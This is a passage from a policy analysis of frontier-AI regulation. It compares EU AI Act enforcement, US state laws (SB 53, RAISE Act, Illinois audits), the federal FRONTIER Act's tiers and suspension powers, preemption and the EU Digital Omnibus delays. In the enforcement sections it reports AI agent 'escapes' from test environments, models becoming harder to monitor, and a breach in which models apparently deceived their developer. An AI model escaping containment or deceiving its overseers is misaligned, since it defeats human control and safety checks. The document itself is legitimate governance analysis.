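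Illinois relies on outside auditors, whom the largest developers must hire every year from 2028. An auditor would need to see much more than the public does to check compliance properly. In the bioweapons example, she would need the test logs, the unredacted framework and the records of who approved the release. By comparing these with the company's promises, she would find that the company had skipped the tests.

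An Illinois auditor would only check the company against its own framework, which might require very little, so the audit wouldn't necessarily show whether the model was safe. An evaluator who tested the model herself might find a danger the company had missed. The AI Office can commission such tests, and the Illinois audits don't replace them.

The developer hires the auditor and presumably pays her too. Financial auditing has the same arrangement, which gives auditors who want to be rehired a reason to be lenient. Auditors in Illinois also face penalties, which give them a reason to be strict. Paying auditors from a public fund, financed by a levy on developers, would remove the company's control over their pay.

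### The first months of enforcement in Europe

The AI Office acted quickly once it had its powers. It sent its first requests for information on August 24, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives August 29, but Henna Virkkunen posted publicly about the requests that weekend, so Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies before the office, is probably right about when the companies received them.

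On September 1 the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). Mondaq reports that more than 30 received requests about copyright alone, which seems inconsistent with Virkkunen's lower figure. The safety requests asked how companies protect their models from theft and other threats, whether independent experts evaluate the models, and how the companies monitor their use after release. Both Chinese and American companies received requests, according to TVN24, and the Commission enclosed guidance on carrying out an outside evaluation.

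The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the office. A company that cooperated early could therefore avoid a formal request. Christoph reports that the Commission's guidelines create a similar incentive, since companies that haven't signed the Code of Practice can expect more requests and will have to give more detail.

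Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent its formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. On October 9 the European Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel to discuss loss of control.

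By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) says that each company received two requests, and that the Commission had their replies by November 24 and hadn't imposed any penalty.

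In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its requests for information. Opening formal proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law.

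California's enforcement record is harder for outsiders to follow. A lawsuit by the attorney general would be public, but the incident reports and risk summaries that companies send the state are not. The PauseAI UK briefing, written in the law's first months, described enforcement as untested. Illinois and New York have no record yet because their acts haven't taken effect.

### A legal theory for the first case

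If the Commission opens a case over the escapes, it will have to explain why the Act applies to a test. Officials have suggested two answers. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes one as saying the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources instead said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

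Suppose a developer builds a weak test environment and, by luck, nothing escapes for a year. Under the first answer, the AI Office would have no case until a model escaped. Under the second, it could act as soon as it learned that the developer hadn't assessed the risk of an escape. The second answer would prevent more harm, but it's harder to reconcile with an Act that exempts research, and either company could challenge it in court.

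### Is the Commission too slow?

Critics want the Commission to move faster. According to Uuk, Axel Voss has said that its working methods don't suit such a fast-changing technology. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

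The Commission looks less slow when compared with its early enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The main duties for large platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks they persuaded other platforms to take the law seriously. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic by January, it will have taken about five months, a similar pace. But AI developers can release several new models in that time, so the companies may have replaced the summer's models before the Commission reaches a decision about them.

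Slow enforcement may also be a political choice. The New York Times found that fears about competitiveness, as well as shortages of staff and money, had slowed the Act's implementation. Bloomberg notes that the probes could worsen tensions with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### Staff

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If the unit concentrated on the 10 or so companies that received safety questions, it would have about four people for each. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose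 models.

The office has had trouble hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, apparently written in 2025, reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. It still had no lead scientific adviser, although applications had closed the previous December. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate of Oxford only when enforcement was about to begin.

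Outside help makes up for some of this. The Scientific Panel has 60 experts, though most also have academic jobs. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so it doesn't have to discover every problem itself. If the Lyon company refused to give the Dublin firm the information it needs for its hiring tool, the firm could complain directly to the office, and a well-documented complaint could lead to an investigation.

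The shortage matters most when the office wants to check a company's claims. According to the open letter, the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, including the computation they used and their evaluation results. If a company reports that its model failed to copy itself in 500 attempts, an official without the skill and computers to repeat the test must take the company's word for it. The Commission is now building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

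### Power, focus and the kind of law

The AI Office has far more power than any American enforcer, as supporters of a general AI law can fairly point out, but this power comes from a few articles on general-purpose models rather than from the Act's breadth. Those articles let the Commission demand access to a frontier model, and a legislature could copy them into a dedicated statute without any rules on hiring software. A narrow bill can also include a way to stop a release, as an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act did. Lawmakers gave that up in negotiations, so the weakness of the final act reflects what they were willing to pass.

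The complaint about divided attention has more support. According to the European Commission, the AI Office's six units include ones for robotics research, health and innovation policy, so most of its staff don't work on safety. The 2026 amendments also made it the only supervisor of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would have to check the tool for bias and the model for catastrophic risks. Having one office supervise both has some benefit, since a flaw in the model might first show up in the product.

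So far, the office's broad remit hasn't visibly kept it from addressing the summer's escapes, which it took up within weeks of gaining its powers. The copyright requests may have taken little of the safety unit's time, if other staff handled them. December 2027 will be a better test, because the high-risk duties begin then and the office will have to supervise far more products.

The claim that a dedicated enforcer would be more focused has hardly been tested. California has a dedicated statute, SB 53, but no dedicated regulator, so officials with other responsibilities enforce its narrow duties. Britain's institute has focus and staff but no legal power over companies. New York's new office will be the closest to a specialist regulator under a dedicated American statute, and its effectiveness will depend heavily on how many technical experts it can hire at state salaries.

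A binding commitment from OpenAI or Anthropic to contain its models better would be good evidence for the European approach, particularly if the AI Office had tested the new safeguards itself. If the office's safety investigations stalled after December 2027 while officials worked through complaints about hiring tools, that would support the critics who think a general regulator takes on too much. The critics would need to show that staff had moved from the investigations to other work, because investigations can also stall for political reasons.

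The most persuasive evidence for a dedicated law would be a small office in New York, or an auditor in Illinois, catching a developer that had broken its own safety promises when the AI Office had received the same company's documents and missed the violation. That would show that focus can make up for a small staff, even if a $1 million penalty changed little at the company. If the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the AI Act doesn't cover testing, the Commission might lose its first big case however many engineers it had. Lawmakers would learn that they need to rewrite the exemption, but very little about which kind of regulator works better.

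## Passing the rules in a package or as a separate bill

New York's new office could lose much of its work soon after it opens, because members of Congress have proposed a federal law that would replace the state frontier acts. They first put the proposal in a large AI package and then moved it into a separate bill.

A package can win votes that a safety bill can't. A representative with no interest in loss of control might vote for one to get money for AI classes in her district's schools. But every added subject brings its own committee and its own opponents. Suppose any one committee has an 80 percent chance of finishing its work on a bill before a Congress ends. If committees act independently, a bill that needs two of them has a 64 percent chance of getting through, and a bill that needs eight has about a 17 percent chance. (Real committees influence one another, and the Speaker can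 set them deadlines, so these figures are only an illustration.)

### One draft, many bills

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its four parts covered frontier AI governance, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research with international cooperation (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The draft also included school lessons on AI, university scholarships and penalties for AI-assisted fraud, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would have given oversight of frontier developers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement with their developers.

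Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft, as a single bill, would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it up and introduced the safety part as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* says that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

It's less clear how many bills the split produced. Saxena writes that the draft was split into 11 bills, and also that 11 bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. The FRONTIER Act can't be one of those 11, because in September it was still waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee. If the Science Committee did approve 11, the package contains at least 12 bills. None of them had reached the House floor by mid-September.

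Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December. Under that plan, the split was a way to get the pieces through the committees, and the House would still vote on a package.

Splitting a draft can also separate provisions that belong together. The table of contents in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists whistleblower protections beside the transparency and review duties. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. Another bill may contain one, but if it failed, federal officials would have less help from employees in enforcing the safety duties.

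### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act sorts companies into tiers by the computation in their models, their revenue and their spending. Each tier adds to the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year; summarize risks from internal use |
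| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion in the same period | Hire a licensed reviewer to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

The June draft used SB 53's test of $500 million in annual revenue. The new test would count the $300 million laboratory from the earlier example as a large developer if it had spent $1 billion in three years. A laboratory that spent far more but kept every model below 10^26 operations would still have no obligations under the bill. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, even if smaller models became dangerous.

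Two of the bill's other provisions go further than SB 53. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so companies could no longer set their own minimums. Companies would also have to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under that provision, provided one of the models involved was above the compute threshold.

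The bill calls its licensed reviewers independent verification organizations. To get a license, an organization would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep up with new technology. It would then report at least every six months to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any problems, and the reviewer another seven to say whether that was adequate. If the reviewer found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

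Unlike an Illinois auditor, these reviewers would judge whether a company's promises were good enough. That is more useful but also harder, because they would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under the bill, regulations would determine when a developer must follow the reviewers' advice.

As in Illinois, developers would choose their own reviewers. The government could revoke the license of a reviewer whose approved models turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the reviewer had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Reviewers would face few other consequences, since the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

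### An official or a judge

The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but it doesn't require companies to keep an off switch, as the AI Kill Switch Act would. The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too imminent to wait, the Secretary could issue the order first.

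If a company receives a provisional order on March 1, it has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by April 10 at the latest. The provisional order lapses on April 15 unless a final order has replaced it. The company can seek ordinary court review only of a final order. For up to six weeks, then, it could bring a constitutional challenge but couldn't ask a judge whether the Secretary had misread the evidence. Violating either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to prison.

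The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Without that clause, a developer could make a small change and claim to have a different model.

The same section would also restrain the government, as it would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. This matters because the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Under the FRONTIER Act, such an order would need a stated basis, an expiry date and eventual court review.

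Anthropic has since written its own draft bill and confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating the draft in Congress. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish the findings, accept independent evaluation and maintain a security program. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of harm above SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds, but only with a judge's approval.

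The two proposals differ on whether a judge is involved before or after the Secretary acts. Requiring a judge's prior approval would protect a company from a Secretary who wanted to punish it for political reasons. Anthropic has an interest in that protection, since the Pentagon banned it in February. Prior approval would cause delay, though American judges can issue emergency orders within hours when the evidence is ready. Even hours might matter if a model were already copying itself to other computers. A judge would also have to assess technical claims quickly, probably without specialist staff. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

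Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The negotiators hadn't agreed on who would run the safety tests and had published no text. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a broader framework from Senator Mark Warner in July, which combined model testing with rules for AI agents, data centers and retraining for workers.

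### How a model is built and how people use it

The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and the Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune plan would all override some state laws. The Great American AI Act had tried to separate rules on building a model from rules on using it. It would have barred states for three years from applying laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. A state could still have stopped a bank from using a biased model, but could not have told the developer how to train it.

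Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports which state laws Trahan's office expected the draft to preempt. They included California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of California's SB 942, because it requires companies to mark AI-generated content. The office said the frontier acts in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," though the draft did not distinguish this from ordinary preemption.

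Rules on building AI are hard to separate from rules on using it. A watermark appears in a finished image, but the developer has to build it in. If a state prohibited chatbots from encouraging teenagers to hurt themselves, it would be regulating use, but a developer might be able to comply only by retraining its model, and it is unclear whether that would make the law one on development. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers warned in a June 16 letter that technology companies would use the preemption clause to challenge state laws in court.

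The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside review of how developers handle that risk, and incident reporting. It also expressly preserves laws that protect minors. AB 2013 and SB 942's marking rules would probably remain in force, because they don't concern catastrophic risk.

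None of those three areas covers off switches, so the clause apparently wouldn't stop California from passing the shutdown duty from SB 1047. A court might still find that the duty conflicted with the federal scheme in some other way.

In one respect, the FRONTIER Act as introduced is harsher on the states than the June draft, because its preemption would last until Congress changed the law, while the draft limited preemption to three years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, who attacked the three-year clause and said that three years was "a lifetime in AI." His complaint would be stronger against the bill as introduced.

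The clause also has two drafting problems. First, a state could argue that an act already in force imposes no "new" obligations, although the sponsors say they are targeting the three frontier acts. Second, the clause has no delayed start. If it took effect on enactment, California could no longer require developers to follow a published framework, while the federal duty to have one would begin up to a year later. The largest developers might then have no binding framework under either law for some months.

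SB 53 can spare companies duplicate incident reports without preemption. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard meets California's reporting duty by doing so, and violates SB 53 if it doesn't. California therefore decides whether the federal rule is good enough. But the provision covers only incident reports, so it wouldn't help a company facing different audit rules in several states.

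Industry wants something more complete. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The argument about compliance costs is more convincing, because a company that must follow 50 definitions of a safety incident will spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on testing.

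On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she calls "floor preemption." The federal rules would override weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in place. The table compares the three versions, though the full text of the revision wasn't public by the end of November.

| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
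| Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | Falls for three years | Falls | Survives if more protective |
| Training-data summaries (AB 2013) | Falls for three years | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| A shutdown duty like SB 1047's | Probably falls for three years | Apparently survives | Apparently survives |
| Rules for banks, employers and other users of AI | Survives | Survives | Survives |

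Someone would have to decide which rules are "more protective," a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is plainly weaker than a 72-hour federal deadline. But another state might require reports within 24 hours, and only for incidents that killed someone. A court could reach different answers depending on whether it compared the deadlines, the definitions or the two laws as a whole.

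### December 2026

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November's midterm elections. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance her revision without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Besides floor preemption, the revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

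The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, up from five when Obernolte introduced it. But by the beginning of December, there was no report of a vote or of the November hearing he had hoped for. Unless Congress passes the bill before the new members take office in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The election makes a stronger safety bill more likely to pass the House, but a Republican president would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. With floor preemption, the bill may also lose the support of companies that were willing to accept audits in exchange for a single national standard.

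Committees could be an obstacle in the next Congress as well. Some Democrats want a select panel on AI, which might let one group of members handle a broad package. Incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

### Canada's combined bill

Four years earlier, in June 2022, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-27, a package that contained a new consumer privacy law, a tribunal to hear privacy cases, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The Act was a general AI law that would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but it left the government to define that term later by regulation.

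Although the AI rules were bundled with other legislation, the Speaker let members of Parliament vote on them separately at second reading, and both parts passed in April 2023. The bill ran into trouble in committee. Critics complained that the government had consulted too few people and left too much to future regulations. The minister responded in late 2023 with extensive amendments, including duties for general-purpose systems, so the committee was studying an AI law that the government was still rewriting. When members went through the bill clause by clause in 2024, they started with privacy and got stuck on disputes over issues such as the proposed tribunal.

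Canadian MPs had not reached the AI part of the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, which killed every unfinished government bill. After the next election, Evan Solomon became Canada's first AI minister. In June 2025 he said the government would emphasize regulation less and the economic benefits of AI more, so the old bill did not resume where it had stopped.

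The package probably slowed the AI law because the committee had to deal with privacy first, but it isn't clear that a separate bill would have passed. The AI part was less finished than the privacy part, and critics had asked the government to remove it so that the privacy reforms could proceed. A separate AI bill would also have died in January 2025 if it had still been in committee.

### How much bundling explains

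The Great American AI Act is poor evidence that packages fail, because nobody introduced it as one bill and no committee rejected it. Its critics mostly objected to preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but wouldn't accept its limits on state law. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor for state rules into a federal ceiling. Removing scholarships and job training from the draft didn't address either objection.

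The disputed trade of safety duties for preemption remained after the package was split. It may even be what keeps the FRONTIER Act viable, since each side gets something it couldn't easily win alone. Trahan's revision will test this by showing whether companies still support the bill when stricter state laws remain in force. Their response will show whether they wanted federal rules for their own sake or supported the bill only in return for preemption.

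Attaching an unpopular provision to a popular bill has not worked well either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from President Trump's main budget bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a second attempt, through the annual defense bill, also failed.

The committee argument has better support. Eleven bills cleared one House committee within weeks, while the safety bill waited in another. But those bills dealt largely with research and technology programs, which are easier to support than preemption. IAPP's *A view from DC* also notes that neither Obernolte nor Trahan has a leadership role on the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the House was away for much of the fall campaign. Any of these problems could delay a bill on one subject.

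In state legislatures, the strength of a bill's opponents or supporters can outweigh its breadth. In Utah, Fiefia's frontier bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable." It was far narrower than the Great American AI Act, though it also had rules on protecting children from chatbots. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although the technology industry had asked him to veto it.

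A legislator with a shutdown clause should therefore probably introduce it separately, so that few committees can delay it, and then look for a larger bill to add it to before the final vote. Obernolte's plan for December followed that order. However, the popular parts of the larger bill, such as research programs and school grants, may pass first, leaving representatives who don't care about safety with no reason to support the safety bill.

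## How the requirements are updated, delayed and weakened

Even after passing a shutdown clause, lawmakers can postpone, narrow or drop it when they next amend the act, before any company has to obey it. Sometimes they should change it, since a test that suits 2026 models may be useless by 2029. But a procedure that makes a requirement easy to improve usually makes it easy to weaken too.

### Who can change the rules

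The European Commission can act fastest by designating a single model as having systemic risk. To change the compute threshold for all models, it must adopt a delegated act, a regulation that updates details lawmakers have left to the Commission. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, restates that the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and that either can extend the period to six. If neither objects in that time, the change takes effect.

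Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power. Otherwise the power lasts until August 2029 and then renews automatically for another five years, unless one of them opposes the renewal at least three months before the current term ends.

The Code of Practice is easier to revise because it isn't legislation. The original AI Act let the Commission formally approve a code and make it generally valid across the EU. The Omnibus removed that option, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect and don't need such approval. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. This change makes the Code a little simpler to update but removes a way to give it more force.

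In California, only the legislature can change SB 53's threshold. The state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the act's definitions each year, but lawmakers can ignore them. An abandoned draft would have had the attorney general report to lawmakers, who would still have decided whether to extend the act to smaller developers. Changing the law can take more than a year. If a small developer's model turned out to be dangerous in October 2027, after the legislature had adjourned for the year, an ordinary bill passed in 2028 would take effect in January 2029.

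New York's final RAISE Act is more flexible than California's law because it gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes.

| Law | Who can change which models it covers | Who can stop the change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for one model | The Commission, by designating it | The EU's courts, if the company sues |
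| EU AI Act, for all models | The Commission, by changing the threshold | The Parliament or the Council |
| SB 53 | The legislature | The governor, by veto |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The Commerce Department, which could only raise the thresholds | Congress, by passing another law |

The European procedure is faster than California's, and elected politicians can veto a change. But the change takes effect if they do nothing, and it could remove duties as easily as add them. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, the Lyon company would lose its automatic systemic-risk duties without a vote in the European Parliament. California's slower procedure makes it harder for an official to weaken SB 53 or to strengthen it.

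Legislators who worry more about missing a dangerous model than about burdening a harmless one could reverse the FRONTIER Act's rule by letting officials lower the threshold on their own and requiring a vote to raise it.

### Laws that expire

A sunset clause makes a law, or part of one, lapse on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Supporters like such clauses because they force a legislature to review rules it wrote with little evidence. But a busy or divided legislature may let a good rule lapse without deciding to.

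The June draft of the Great American AI Act limited its preemption of state law to three years. If Congress had enacted it in January 2027, states could have resumed regulating model development in January 2030. Companies that wanted a single set of national rules would have had to persuade Congress to act again before then. If the safety duties themselves had expired after three years, companies that disliked them would only have had to wait for them to lapse.

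Legislators therefore have to decide who should benefit if nobody acts. The EU chose the opposite default for the Commission's power to change the threshold, and that power continues unless someone objects.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's duties for hiring tools, credit scoring and other listed high-risk uses were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a plan to simplify EU digital law. Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, reported that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat. The final regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

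Companies now have until December 2, 2027 to comply for the listed uses. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the deadline moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. This later deadline will usually apply to the maker of a tumor-finding program. The postponed duties include human oversight under Article 14 and robustness under Article 15.

For some products the delay will be permanent. If the Dublin firm lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool without ever meeting the high-risk duties. It loses this exemption if it significantly changes the design, and software companies rarely leave a product alone for long. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The original Act already had an exemption of this kind, but the later date lets another 16 months' worth of products qualify.

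The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026. The Omnibus changed only one article in the chapter on these models, the one on approving codes of practice.

In the preamble to the Omnibus, lawmakers explain the delay by saying that compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards weren't ready and governments had been slow to set up national authorities. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli finds the point about authorities stronger, because the Act needs national enforcers but doesn't legally need standards. Companies can show compliance in other ways. Still, without a standard for Article 15, the maker of an X-ray program would have to guess how many missed tumors a regulator would accept.

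Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU AI Act's main faults are in its design, and that a later deadline doesn't fix them. The same standards have to work for health care, policing and schools, so one that suits a hospital may mean almost nothing to a police force. Few organizations are qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once. A company that couldn't comply in 2026 because a standard didn't exist may still be waiting for it in December 2027.

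Raposo also objects that only a few frontier developers can say confidently whether a model passes 10^25 operations. This objection is weaker, because a company far below the threshold doesn't need a precise count, and the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Her worry about standards is harder to answer, and the lawmakers seem to share it, since they tell the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time to avoid further delays.

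She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that complicated rules favor companies with the most lawyers and money, so her criticism doesn't imply that the EU should have kept the old dates. Someone who wants stricter duties could accept her account of the problem and still prefer a different solution.

### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and lawmakers had rewritten much of it by the following March. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) describes an unusual state procedure that lets a governor sign a bill in return for legislative leaders' promise to introduce a second bill containing the changes the governor wants. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless lawmakers replaced its whole text with that of California's SB 53. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul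 signs watered down AI regs* (2025), her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, but legislators won back some of what she had cut.

| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Spent over $100 million on computation to train frontier models | Had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
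| Casualties needed for the gravest category of harm | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if someone died or suffered bodily injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The incident reporting requirement also became narrower. Gluck shows that the first version also covered a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave evidence of an increased risk. An incident like the Hugging Face breach would have fit those categories without proof that the models had deceived OpenAI, though the company could still have argued that the breach didn't show an increased risk of critical harm.

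According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul wrote that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." That is a reasonable objection to the ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk," but it doesn't explain why she also wanted lower fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the lower fines as a way of bringing the act closer to SB 53.

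The rewrite also strengthened parts of the act. It lowered the casualty figure, so the act covers more disasters, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes additions on incident response, ownership disclosures and regulatory oversight. The new office may restore some of what the legislature gave up if it uses its rulemaking power well.

### Colorado's replacement

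Colorado passed a general AI law in 2024 covering AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and education. The National Law Review compares its treatment of "high-risk" systems to the EU AI Act's. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite his "reservations," and lawmakers tried and failed to amend it in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

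Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Colorado delayed the start of its 2024 AI law from February to June 30, 2026, as the law faced industry criticism and a federal legal challenge. On May 14, Governor Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced it. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) confirms that the 2024 law never took effect.

Colorado's new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, and applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the old duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. A lender that uses a scoring program, for example,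 will still have to disclose information and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

Colorado's law shows how a postponement can give opponents time to win a repeal. It is weak evidence of how a general law would treat duties on frontier models, because it covered consumer decisions and not catastrophic risk.

### Bargaining, repeal and preemption

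People who prefer dedicated statutes warn that whenever lawmakers reopen a general law, they may trade its safety provisions for something unrelated. The Omnibus gives this some support. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators expected a deal in late April 2026, but disagreements over the list of product laws delayed it. Makers of hiring tools could not know whether their own duties would begin in August until negotiators settled a dispute about other products.

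Lawmakers also exempted machinery from most of the AI Act. By August 2028, new rules under the EU's machinery law must reflect the Act's requirements, including robustness and human oversight. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit those requirements where product law already gives equal protection. Neither change is supposed to make people less safe, but the Commission's machinery rules will now determine how robust a factory robot must be.

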